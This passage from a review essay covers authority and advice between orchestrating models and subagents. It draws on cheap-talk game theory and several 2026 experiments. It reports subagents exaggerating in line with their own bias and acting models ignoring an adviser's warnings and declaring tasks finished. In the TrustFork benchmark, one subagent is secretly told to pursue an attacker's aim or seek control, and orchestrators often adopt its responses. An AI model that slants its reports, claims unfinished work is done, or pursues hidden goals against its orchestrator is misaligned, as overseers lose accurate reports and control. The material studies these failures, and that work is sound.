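| Best permitted set in theory | All three actions | Patch or partial rewrite | Patch only |
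| Managers permitted three actions | 66% | 14% | 13% |
| Managers permitted two | 29% | 64% | 45% |
| Managers permitted one | 5% | 23% | 42% |
| Gain from delegating, in theory | 22.5 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Gain from delegating, observed | 21.2 | 0.9 | −9.5 |
| Gain from advice, observed | 23.0 | 9.6 | −3.5 |
| Managers delegated when they could choose | 37% | 35% | 29% |

Managers tightened the limits as conflict became more likely, but not enough. When the chance of conflict was 60%, they permitted more than one action in 58% of cases, though they would have earned more by choosing a patch every time. Workers showed little restraint in return for being trusted. When they had full authority and there was a conflict, they took the replacement 75% to 87% of the time. They also rarely retaliated against limits. When both sides would have liked a replacement but the manager had excluded it, workers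 chose the action that paid nobody anything in at most 10% of cases.

When the workers could only advise, they reported the truth or recommended the right action in at least 92% of cases in the three situations without conflict. In the fourth situation, they disclosed the conflict in 2%, 7% and 12% of cases as its likelihood rose from 25% to 60%, and otherwise mostly asked for a partial rewrite or a replacement. Honesty was almost always the most profitable choice in the first three situations, so the high rates there are weak evidence of an honest character.

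At 60% conflict, though, the theory predicts that workers' messages would carry no information. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few trusting managers may explain why the messages carried some. If all managers ignored messages and chose a patch, a worker who had found several faults would earn nothing whatever the message. If a share γ of managers believed every message, telling the truth would earn that worker 100γ on average. When γ exceeds one tenth, a worker who has found faults everywhere also does better by saying so. Strategic workers then tell the truth in all three situations where there is no conflict, so strategic managers have some reason to listen.

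The form of the message mattered a little. At 40% conflict, workers who could only make factual statements were open about the conflict in 15.7% of the relevant cases, compared with 2.5% for workers who could only recommend an action. If models behave like these workers, an orchestrator may do slightly better to ask "what did you find?" than "what should I do?", even when it can't check the answer.

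Managers delegated in only about a third of cases, with no clear trend as conflict became more likely. When the experimenters removed the option to restrict the worker, delegation fell to 15% when the chance of conflict was 40%, and to 6% when it was 60%. The reluctance to delegate was mostly sensible here, though it looks like the reluctance Lai and Lim found. Managers did significantly better with advice than with delegation when the chance of conflict was 40%, and neither was significantly better at 25% or 60%.

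At 25% and 40% conflict, the results came close to the equilibrium in which both sides randomize, where advice would gain 24.1 and 11.3, even though the participants didn't settle on the equilibrium probabilities. At 25% conflict, for instance, workers facing a conflict asked for a replacement 54% of the time instead of 91%. But they were unpredictable enough, and the managers sceptical enough, for advice to work. So the earlier worry that an orchestrator and a new subagent wouldn't settle on the right probabilities may matter less than it seemed.

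### Models report the truth plus their bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models as senders. Four had no extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B), and four were reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). Each prompt gave the model ω, its bias b and both sides' payoffs, and asked for one short message. The researchers used five levels of b and 200 values of ω. One version of the ordinary prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximize its own payoff, and one stressed honesty. The study made 39,569 calls in total, including those for two further sets of prompts that described the equilibrium.

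The receiver was a statistical program that learned which values of ω went with some of a model's messages, then estimated ω from the rest. The researchers measured information on a scale from 0, where the messages give no information about ω, to 1, where they identify which of 20 equal parts of the range contains ω.

| Bias b | Information in equilibrium | Information from models | Reader's loss in equilibrium | Reader's loss with models | Loss under authority |
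| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0033 | about 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0132 | about 0 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0263 | 0.0011 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0352 | 0.0019 | 0.0144 |

(The information figures leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its calls. The reader's losses with models are the senders' median losses minus b².)

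The models reported single numbers rather than intervals, typically ω + b to several decimal places. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. It made almost no difference whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty.

Cai and Wang's senders who named the action they wanted used this same strategy, which works best against a receiver that believes everything. It's hard to call the reports honest or dishonest, because a message containing only the number 0.42 could be a false claim about ω or a frank recommendation, and the ordinary prompts didn't tell the models which to send.

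### Could the models have been vaguer?

To test whether the models could work out the equilibrium, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them that in equilibrium the messages divide the range into intervals, and how many there are. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on b, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

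These answers don't show that the models derived the intervals, since the formula is standard and probably appears in their training data. The researchers therefore also gave the models an interval count that was too high by two, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and stated the true equilibrium interval in 9% to 35% of messages, compared with at most 2% for the other models. GPT-5.5 mostly used the wrong number and sent labels such as "Interval 9", so it may have been reproducing a pattern for whatever number it received.

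The researchers' first analysis missed this ability. Their program read the first number in each message as a quantity, which worked for bare numbers. But it also read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and fitted one line through both. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the exact seven-interval solution in 80% of its messages, yet the program scored the model's information at 0.17 and counted two intervals. After the researchers changed the program to treat intervals, labels and plain values separately, the score was 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. They also added a check of the message text that didn't use a fitted program. An orchestrator that compares reports from many subagents could make the same mistake, and could easily avoid it by requiring all reports to use one format.

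Even the models that could find the equilibrium didn't use it unless they were told about it. They also did better without it, because reporting in intervals doesn't help a sender whose reader has adapted to its messages, as this program had. Telling the models about the intervals raised their own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

The experiment therefore can't show that models would avoid being vague when vagueness would benefit them. It also doesn't show whether a model would exaggerate more if it noticed the receiver's correction, because the models weren't told how the receiver would read their messages.

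### What a predictable exaggeration is worth

If subagents do report ω + b, the comparison between advice and authority changes. Suppose the excess b varies from task to task, with mean μ and variance τ². An orchestrator that subtracts μ from every report loses τ² on average, or slightly less if it also uses what it already knows about ω. If the subagent would apply the same excess when it acts, delegating the decision loses μ² + τ² on average. Asking for advice and correcting it therefore reduces the average loss by about μ² compared with delegating.

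| Subagent's excess | Loss after subtracting μ | Loss under authority |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Always 0.12 | 0 | 0.0144 |
| 0.12 on half the tasks, otherwise none | 0.0036 | 0.0072 |
| 0.06 or 0.18, equally often | 0.0036 | 0.0180 |
| 0.12 too much or 0.12 too little, equally often | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |

An orchestrator that takes the reports at face value loses μ² + τ², the same as if it had handed over the decision, and it also has to read the reports. Cai and Wang's receivers were in a similar position, because the messages contained a good deal of information and they used it poorly.

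The correction can be imprecise, because subtracting the wrong amount adds only the square of the error to the loss. Any correction between zero and 2μ is better than none. If μ is 0.12, an orchestrator could subtract 0.05 or 0.20 and still do better than by letting the subagent decide. If it estimates μ from n earlier checked reports, its loss is τ²(1 + 1/n), which is lower than the loss from letting the subagent decide when n exceeds τ²/μ². For a subagent whose excess averages 0.05 (μ) and typically varies by 0.10 (τ), five checked reports are enough.

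The correction helps little when the subagent is nearly unbiased. At b = 0.01 it reduces the loss by only 0.0001, and the effort of reading the report probably outweighs that gain. It matters most for moderate biases, between about 0.08 and 0.29, where full authority was better than cheap talk but still left a substantial loss. At b = 0.12, even the best cap leaves a loss of 0.0121, while the models' reports left 0.0019.

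A subagent's reports may also overstate the needed changes by a different amount than its rewrites exceed them. Zhu and colleagues measured over-editing in finished repairs, not in reports. A subagent could correctly report that 0.30 of the module needs rewriting and then rewrite 0.42 of it. The orchestrator could rely on that report as it stands, and subtracting 0.12 from it would make the estimate too low. An orchestrator should therefore estimate μ from earlier reports, not from earlier rewrites.

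### Would the pattern survive training?

The models in this experiment weren't trained on the game. If a developer trained subagents with rewards that depend on what the orchestrator does with their reports, the subagents could learn to exaggerate more.

Simulations with simpler learning programs give some idea of what might happen. Condorelli and Furlan had a sender and a receiver learn Crawford and Sobel's game by trial and error. According to later papers, the sender communicated a substantial amount of information, but tended to communicate less as the sender's bias grew.

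In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a case where only the sender has to learn. For each value of ω, the sender keeps a running estimate of how well each message has worked. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. The receiver always knows the sender's current habits and responds to each message with the average value of ω for which the sender sends it.

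When the two sides' interests agree, the sender learns to communicate even if its messages start out meaningless. With 21 possible values of ω, it always achieved at least 98% of the possible benefit. Calvano and colleagues proved that when the bias is above a small threshold, the sender never settles on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, it kept changing its language.

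A sender that finds ω to be 0.30 learns to use the message that has meant 0.35, because that message gets it a larger action. A sender that finds 0.35 then has to share its message with a lower value, so it switches to a higher message too. Eventually senders stop using the bottom message except in random trials, and the receiver treats it as uninformative and responds with 0.5. Senders that find values near the middle then learn to use it, and the cycle repeats. Only the highest values of ω stay grouped under a shared message.

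Although the language never settles, both sides do better on average than in the best equilibrium. This result may not carry over to an orchestrator, because the receiver in these simulations keeps up with every change. Calvano and colleagues expect that a receiver that learned more slowly than the sender would get less information, because the sender would keep adjusting to habits the receiver had already dropped. They suggest that the exaggeration could then grow or communication could collapse into babbling, but they haven't tested this.

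The correction from the last section gives a rough estimate of how much a delay would increase the orchestrator's loss. Suppose the excess in a subagent's reports grows by 0.01 with each task, and the orchestrator subtracts the average excess of the last 20. Its correction is always about 0.105 too small, which adds 0.011 to its loss and removes most of its advantage over a subagent that decides for itself with a bias of 0.12. Averaging only the last four reduces the added loss to 0.0006. An orchestrator whose subagents are still learning should therefore give recent checks much more weight than old ones.

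The timing of the correction also matters. A subagent trained with readers who take its reports at face value has no reason to add more than b, so an orchestrator that starts subtracting b only after training ends would recover ω. If the orchestrator subtracts b while the subagent is still learning from the results, the subagent can learn to add it back.

Unlike these programs, language models start out with a language. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the sender settled on the ordinary vocabulary when it faced a small penalty for departing from a message's ordinary meaning, or when some receivers took messages literally. Training for honesty might act as such a penalty and keep "0.42" meaning something near 0.42.

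Experiments with people suggest that competition between advisers can make exaggeration grow. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with privately known preferences advised one receiver at the same time. As in Cai and Wang's experiment, the senders revealed more than equilibrium allows and consistently exaggerated, but over time the exaggeration increased and communication broke down. Two subagents with unknown biases would be in much the same position if they learned from which of their reports the orchestrator followed. A correction for their exaggeration, estimated from early reports, would soon be out of date.

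## What happens when authority is moved within a team of language models?

The experiments on language models in the last section measured how much an adviser's messages reveal. Several studies from 2026 instead measured whether the finished work is better when one model or another makes the decisions, using tasks such as repairing software and writing reports.

### A strong model that advises or acts

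*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) paired a cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort, with a more capable one from the same family, Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. The strong model did the whole task in one arrangement, and in the others it advised the cheap model, which did the task. The adviser read everything that had happened so far and recommended next steps, but it couldn't run tools or submit an answer, and the cheap model could ignore its advice.

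The cheap model could receive advice at most four times per task, whether before a new step, when progress stalled, or just before it handed in its work. The researchers tried several rules for timing the advice. One fixed rule provided it near the start, near the end and during stalls. Another rule came from a small controller that they trained on separate tasks. The controller distinguished 24 situations by how far the work had got, whether the latest output showed an error, and whether the cheap model had already had advice. For each situation, it estimated the chance of success with and without advice, subtracted a small penalty per consultation, and picked the better option.

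The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported bugs in real software), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (varied command-line tasks) and the telecom part of τ²-bench (customer service). Each cell shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost of one run through the test set.

| Arrangement | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench Telecom |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Cheap model alone | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
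| Advice at random moments | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
| Advice at every opportunity | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
| Advice at fixed moments | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
| Advice at learned moments | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
| Strong model alone | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

The strong model did best on all three benchmarks when it had full authority, but using it as an adviser was cheaper. Advice at learned moments recovered 68%, 44% and 81% of the performance gap between the two models, for less than half of what the strong model cost alone. On SWE-bench, this approach solved 48% of the tasks for $22. Giving the strong model full control of a random 68% of the tasks would achieve the same result for about $35. A router that used task descriptions to assign each task to one of the two models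 in advance solved only 30% for $25, probably because the need for help often becomes clear only after work has started.

Timing mattered most on SWE-bench. A cheap model that asks at every opportunity can use up its four consultations before it has anything to submit, whereas the learned rule saved more than half of its consultations for that point. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit from four to ten, the model that asked at every opportunity solved 54.7% of SWE-bench tasks, 20.7 points more than before. This beat the learned rule, but it cost $27.81 and used about twice as many consultations. On Terminal-Bench the higher limit added 4 points, and on τ²-bench success fell while the cost rose by $5. The differences between the better rules on Terminal-Bench are too small to interpret, since results there varied by about 5 points from run to run.

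Neither model had anything to gain by misleading the other, so b was presumably close to zero. The study isolates ability and the uptake of advice but gives no evidence about bias. It also can't fully separate the effect of making the decisions from the effect of writing the code, because the strong model did both when it was in charge.

Advice can also be better value than running the acting model at a higher effort setting. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes an adviser trained on the past failures of the model it advises. On a finance benchmark, its advice added 23% to the cost of each query, but the advised model still cost 37% less than the same model at its high-effort setting and scored higher.

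### Advice that the acting model ignores

On SWE-bench, ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of the failures that remained under the learned rule, or about 45 of the 150 attempts. Following the advice probably wouldn't have fixed all of them, since that would have raised the success rate to 78%, well above what the adviser achieved alone. On τ²-bench, the cheap model rarely ignored advice.

A language model classified these failures. The researchers checked 40 of its classifications by hand and agreed with 35, though with only 7 of the 10 from the learned rule. In every checked case where the adviser's last message warned that the work was off track, the cheap model received the warning, corrected nothing and declared the task finished.

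*Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a system where specialist models comment and a single model acts. The acting model changed its next step in 3 of the 12 rounds where the advice differed from its plan, and in 30 of the 75 where the advice confirmed the plan. Disagreement therefore didn't make a change more likely, although 12 rounds is a very small sample.

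Partial uptake has a simple consequence in the terms used earlier. Let α be the chance that the deciding model acts on advice, whether or not the advice is good. As before, v is its expected loss if it acts alone, and b² + s² is the loss if the adviser decides. With advice, the expected loss is

- (1 − α)v + α(b² + s²)

This loss always lies between the other two. Advice of this kind can save money, but it can't produce better decisions than the better of the two models would make alone. Forcing the deciding model to obey would set α to 1, in effect giving the adviser authority. In the billing example, suppose v is 0.03, the adviser's bias is 0.20 and its typical error is 0.10. Always obeying the adviser gives a loss of 0.05, while ignoring it half the time gives 0.04, so ignoring advice partly protects the deciding model from a biased adviser.

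Advice can beat both options if the deciding model follows good advice more often than bad, but models don't do this reliably. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested three models by giving them wrong answers to questions they had already answered correctly. Labelling the wrong answer as a teammate's or a tool's made no detectable difference compared with giving no source. Telling the models to put the evidence first didn't reduce the harm either, though few answers changed in some conditions. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that equally reliable advice can help a model on questions where it is weak and harm it where it is strong. In one comparison, a suggestion cut a model's rate of correct answers from 76% to 22%.

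So the same kind of system can ignore a sound warning about its code and accept a wrong answer to a question. One possible reason, which none of these studies tests, is that accepting an answer takes no further work, while acting on a warning means reopening a finished task.

### Strong managers and weak workers

In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026), a stronger model managed a weaker one. The manager, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could read and write text but couldn't open the code. The worker, GPT-5-mini, had full access to it. The manager sent the worker to investigate, wrote a plan from its reports, and then approved the worker's changes or asked for revisions. This setup is similar to the billing example, where the orchestrator decides from reports on code it hasn't read.

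| Arrangement | Share of 200 software repairs solved |
| :- | :- |
| Strong manager, weak worker | 62% |
| Strong model alone | 60% |
| Strong reviewer, weak worker | 53% |
| Weak model alone | 51% |

The managed pair matched the strong model working alone and, by Liu's estimates, used about 6,600 strong-model tokens per task instead of 30,000. Most of the benefit came from having the strong model direct the investigation and write the plan. When it only reviewed finished work, it added just 2 points to the weak model's solo score.

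When GPT-5-mini, a weak model, managed another copy of itself, the pair solved 21 of 50 tasks, and a single copy solved 22 of the same 50. Liu concludes that management does harm when the manager and worker are equally capable, but a difference of one task is too small to establish that. The managed pair did use about five times as many tokens for no visible gain.

Liu also varied how much freedom the worker had, again on 50 tasks.

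| Worker's instructions | Solved | No valid change produced |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Follow the plan exactly | 52% | 8 tasks |
| Use own judgement throughout | 54% | 5 tasks |
| Use own judgement first, then follow corrections exactly | 64% | 0 tasks |

Fully obedient and fully free workers got nearly the same results, but for different reasons. An obedient worker got stuck when the manager was wrong about the code, while a free one drifted from the plan and made unrelated changes. In the mixed arrangement, the manager learned what the code was like from the worker's first attempt, so its binding corrections could be more precise. In one task from an earlier version of the system, the worker succeeded only because it added something the plan had left out. The advantage of the mixed arrangement is still tentative, since Liu found that the scores of identical setups can differ by 10 points on small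 sets of tasks.

In early trials, the manager solved at most one of five tasks when it had direct access to the code, compared with two or three when it didn't. With access, it tended to open a file and wrongly conclude that somebody had already fixed the fault. Five tasks are too few to show that managers should be denied access to the code, but they do show that more access doesn't guarantee a better-informed decision.

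### More authority for a weak model

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) tests more directly how a model's ability should affect the limits on its authority. In a simulated defence game, four defenders try to stop two or four intruders from entering a region within 40 seconds. A formula scores each defender's possible tasks, and an automatic auction uses the scores to assign the tasks. With low authority, a defender's model can only choose among prepared settings and preferences. With high authority, it sets the formula's 12 weights itself and can drop an intruder from consideration.

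When the defenders used a cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, intruders got through in 15% of games at low authority and 53% at high authority. At high authority, Flash-Lite reduced the weight on scouting and on covering the region, so intruders went unseen for longer. In games with four intruders, perfect communication and high authority, a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, let intruders through in 7 of 30 games, compared with 23 of 30 for Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite at low authority did as well as Sol at high authority.

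Limits can therefore be useful even when a model has no bias, because they rule out some of its worst mistakes. But Ullah and colleagues didn't run the stronger model with low authority, so it's unclear whether that model gained anything from the extra freedom.

They also compared defenders who chose their own tasks with a team in which one model gave all the orders. Leaving aside games with false reports, intruders got through in 32% of games against the central commander and 29% against defenders who chose independently. That difference is well within the margin of error, so moving authority to the defenders had little effect by itself. When defenders chose for themselves and the auction program resolved conflicts, the figure fell to 15%. Without the auction, two or more defenders often chased the same intruder or did the same job.

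Some games included a defender that reported a false position for an intruder. The cheap commander failed in 22 of 60 of these games, up from 15 of 60 with honest reports. The stronger commander failed in 4 of 60, down from 8 of 60. That drop is probably chance, but the stronger model clearly coped better with false reports.

### What happens when revision is compulsory

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested the effect of letting a manager model reject a worker's output and require another attempt. Teams of five models, acting as researcher, analyst, writer, critic and manager, wrote business reports about 43 gaming laptops using product specifications and customer reviews. Two teams with the same models in the same roles reported on each laptop. In one, the manager could force up to two revisions per report. In the other, it could only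 add comments that the workers didn't have to follow.

Five language models scored the reports from 1 to 5. In the table, d is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A positive d for a score means the comment-only team did better.

| Measure | Manager only comments | Manager can force revision | Result |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Usefulness | 4.72 | 4.62 | d = 0.42, p = 0.009 |
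| Clarity of writing | 4.45 | 4.36 | d = 0.34, p = 0.030 |
| Accuracy of specifications | 4.52 | 4.54 | d = −0.05, p = 0.76 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 | 53% more with forced revision |
| Tokens per report | 49,370 | 74,781 | 51.5% more with forced revision |

Quality differed by about a tenth of a point, but giving the manager more power didn't improve any of the three scores and made the process much more expensive. Although the reports were about equally long, the difference in clarity came entirely from conciseness. The judges seem to have treated words such as "may" and "could" as padding.

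The drafts show that the extra hedging came in during revision. The first drafts from teams with a powerful manager hedged no more than the finished reports from the other teams. In the 31 runs where the writer revised, the second draft had 1.95 more hedging words per 1,000 than the first. In the typical revision, the writer kept 88% of the previous draft, softened its claims and added a few qualifications, but didn't rethink the analysis. In the 11 runs where the manager never demanded a revision of any worker's output, the reports were no worse than those from the comment-only teams.

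In the teams whose managers could force revisions, each demand for a revision was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity. But managers chose which work to send back, so they may have demanded more revisions of weaker work. Excluding the three runs in which the manager asked for another revision after reaching its limit also halves the estimate.

The teams differed in more than authority. In the comment-only teams, work moved forward once and then ended, so the writer never produced a second draft. The experiment therefore compares a process that allows revision with one that doesn't, and it can't show whether writers would have hedged less if revisions had been optional. Managers with more power also read the team's whole record, while the others read only the latest output.

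The judges disagreed considerably about absolute scores, but all five favoured the comment-only reports on usefulness, and that result holds whichever judge is left out. The clarity result loses statistical significance if any one of three particular judges is left out. Two people also compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team wrote which. They preferred the comment-only report in 21 of 39 choices, close to an even split, and often disagreed with each other. The count of hedging words doesn't depend on the judges, but it doesn't show whether the hedging was evasive or justified. For example, it might be more accurate to write that a battery fault "may" come from poor cooling than that it does.

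Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority improves quality when a manager can verify the work and harms it when the manager can only give an opinion. Their conclusion fits the theory of verification, but their experiment didn't test it. The specifications were the only part they could check mechanically, and under a stricter measure 85 of the 86 reports got all of them right, so the manager had almost nothing to correct there. A proper test would compare revisions triggered by a failed check with revisions triggered by the manager's opinion.

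### People with an adviser, a coach or a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), the principals were 243 people, who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colours differently and knew only their own values. Everyone played three games with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a different role in each. As an adviser, it proposed a move that the person could edit or reject. As a coach, it commented on a move the person had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the person couldn't veto it. On every turn, people could also play without help.

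The table compares groups' gains with those of earlier groups that had no AI. Gains range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest gain possible, and the groups without AI averaged 0.537.

| Role of the AI | Change in group's gain | People who would choose it for future games |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Adviser | +0.006 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 19% |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. The gain with a delegate has a p-value of 0.033, or 0.10 after correction for the three comparisons, so it is suggestive at best. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, which weakens the comparison.

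Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to people filtering out good advice. People who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and they made the trade smaller more often than they made it larger. Only 31% changed an offer after hearing from the coach. People deciding whether to accept someone else's offer kept their original decision 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

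The results of individual trades fit this explanation poorly. Accepted offers that people made with the adviser's help created almost as much value as accepted offers from the delegate (3.20 against 3.29), and there were about as many of them. The gap was larger for offers that people made without help, which created 2.68 in games with an adviser and 3.11 in games with a delegate. Filtering can't directly explain this gap, because those offers involved no AI. People may have learned from the delegate's offers, or the better negotiators may have preferred to make their own offers when the only alternative was a delegate.

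The model's delay may also have mattered. It took about 10 seconds to respond in a 60-second turn, which left people less time to consider the response when the model was an adviser or a coach. A delegate needed no further input from them.

People may have had a slightly different goal from the one the model was built for. The study measures the total value of the chips, while human players often favour equal swaps that seem fair. Someone who makes the model's offer more modest may be correcting what they consider a bias, even if the change reduces the measured gain.

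### Ability, checking and interests

The studies differ in so many ways that their results can't settle a general ranking of authority and advice.

| Study | Who decides | Who is abler | What the party in charge can check | Whether interests differ |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Sowietzki and colleagues | Cheap model or strong model | Strong model | The results of its own tools | No |
| Liu | Manager, with more or less freedom for the worker | Manager, except when both are the same model | The worker's reports and changes | No |
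| Ullah and colleagues | Commander or defenders, within varying limits | Depends on the models used | What sensors and teammates report | Only when a defender sends false reports |
| Agachan and colleagues | Writer, or manager through forced revision | Neither by design | Mainly the product specifications | No |
| Zhu, Thain and colleagues | Person or model | Model, on average | Own chip values, but not other players' | Possibly, over fairness |

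Binding corrections seemed to help Liu's workers but not the writers in the laptop study. One possible reason is that code is easier to check than a report, since software can automatically detect an invalid code change, though Liu's manager couldn't run the code and mostly judged changes by reading them. The difference could equally be due to Liu's manager being stronger than its worker. The laptop study assigned models to roles at random, so a manager was often no better able than the writer to judge the report.

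None of these studies gave a subagent a known bias and then compared its advice with its decisions. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did set the bias, but their models only sent messages. The prediction that a modestly biased subagent should decide is therefore untested in working teams of language models. A direct test could use the billing task with a program that knows the right fraction to rewrite. Researchers would reward the subagent for rewriting a fixed amount more than that, then let it act in half the runs and only advise in the rest.

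## Do orchestrating models give authority to the right subagent?

The theory assumes the orchestrator knows each subagent's bias and weighs its reports accordingly. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* tests something close to this assumption with the TrustFork benchmark, in which one of four subagents has a bad goal and the orchestrator doesn't know which.

### One untrustworthy subagent among four

Each of the 1,890 tasks involves ordinary work, such as freeing disk space, in a setting with a hidden danger, such as a malicious script. The researchers privately instruct one subagent to ignore the risk, pursue the attacker's aim or seek control, while the other three serve the user. The orchestrator can't open or change files itself. In some tasks it may consult any number of subagents, and in others it must consult exactly two or all four.

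The benchmark follows authority through four stages, which in the billing example would be:

- scope: who gets the work of rewriting the module
- verification: who checks the rewrite
- adoption: whose recommendation the orchestrator follows
- execution: who changes the code

An orchestrator can trust a subagent at one stage but not at another. In one run, the orchestrator relied mainly on the risky response but still refused to copy the suspicious code the user had asked for.

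The researchers tested eight orchestrating models in up to three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and carries messages between agents. They tested 16 systems in total, with 27,826 valid runs. When evidence from another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still adopted that response or let the risky subagent act in 72.0% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 48.0% to 100% across systems.

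The researchers classified only 760 runs, under 3% of the total, as cases where authority persisted after a contradiction, so the 72% average is not a failure rate for all runs. Often there was no contradiction. In the OpenCode harness, nothing contradicted any response in 73.2% of tasks when the orchestrator could consult freely, or in 48.8% when it had to consult everyone. The average also gives each system equal weight, however few contradictions it encountered. That may be why Kimi-K2.6 has the worst rate, 100%, although its runs ended with less harm than most.

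A language model judged what happened in each run. Experts rescored 96 runs and agreed with the model about this event in 89 of them (92.7%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72. These two figures imply that the event occurred in only about 15 of the 96 runs. The experts and the model disagreed on seven runs, which is a lot compared with 15, so 72.0% is a rough estimate.

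The orchestrators also made poor use of good advice. When they consulted all four subagents and at least one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Consulting all four brought in more evidence against the risky response, but also more that seemed to support it. Compared with free consultation, it roughly halved the rate at which orchestrators adopted unsafe claims, from 63.8% to 33.5%, but reduced the share of tasks in which the risk spread by only five percentage points.

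Orchestrators adopted unsafe advice in 34.9% of tasks when they checked it independently and in 63.8% when they did not. This difference may be partly because orchestrators check more when they are already suspicious. When all four subagents had reported and a contradiction arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. Once a subagent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

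### Labels and job titles

TrustFork's orchestrators often saw labels giving each subagent's model, its capability tier or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family. They obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks with truthful family labels and 74.6% with reversed ones. The difference was smaller for execution, which the risky response governed in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. In the paper's paired examples, the set of subagent models changes along with the label, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

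The researchers hid the labels from one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, and recorded eight measures of failure in each of three harnesses. Hiding the labels improved 20 of the 24 results, and the orchestrator missed fewer risks in every harness, but harm at the end of the task rose slightly in two. Certifying the labels as genuine increased that harm in all three. A genuine label is not evidence that a subagent's instructions are sound, and certification may have made the orchestrator rely on the label more.

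Job titles can have a similar effect. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of a model discuss which of two texts was better. One copy was called "General Public" and the other had a title such as "Judge" or "Expert". For two sets of texts, the table shows how many percentage points the "General Public" copy's agreement with the other copy's initial opinion rose between the first and fourth turns.

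| Titles | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Judge, Foreman, Management | 2 and 10 | 10 and 11 |
| Supervisor, Leader, Mentor | 8 and 18 | 12 and 9 |
| Specialist, Expert, Attorney | 8 and 14 | 10 and 8 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that titles suggesting expertise or personal respect have more influence than titles suggesting formal power. Their figures support this for GPT-4o but not for DeepSeek R1, whose copies already agreed so often that agreement had little room to rise. Both models are now old. The texts also had no correct ranking, so the study can't show whether following the title made the judgements worse.

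Titled copies had influence mainly because they kept their first opinion while the other copy gave way. This influence disappeared when the titled copy was neutral. An orchestrator that names a subagent "tax expert" may therefore get firmer advice that is no better informed.

### Telling reliable subagents from unreliable ones

Some models are very good at judging how much to rely on a partner when they have the necessary numbers. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they had to decide three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The prompts stated how reliable partners tended to be and what each option cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, and the weakest model, Qwen3.8 27B, did so in 56.5%.

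In TrustFork, the same GPT-5.6 Sol followed the contradicted response in about half the relevant cases (48.6% in OpenCode). The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason for this result is that the orchestrator in TrustFork has no information about how reliable each subagent is, as is usually true of real orchestrators.

The other models in Chu and Huang's study often bought tests that cost more than they were worth. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Claude Sonnet 5 bought an unnecessary test in 29 of 32 scenarios. In 14 of 15 scenarios where a slightly more expensive division of work would have revealed which partners were reliable, it chose the option with the lowest immediate cost. Frequent checking is therefore not a sign that a model is weighing advice well.

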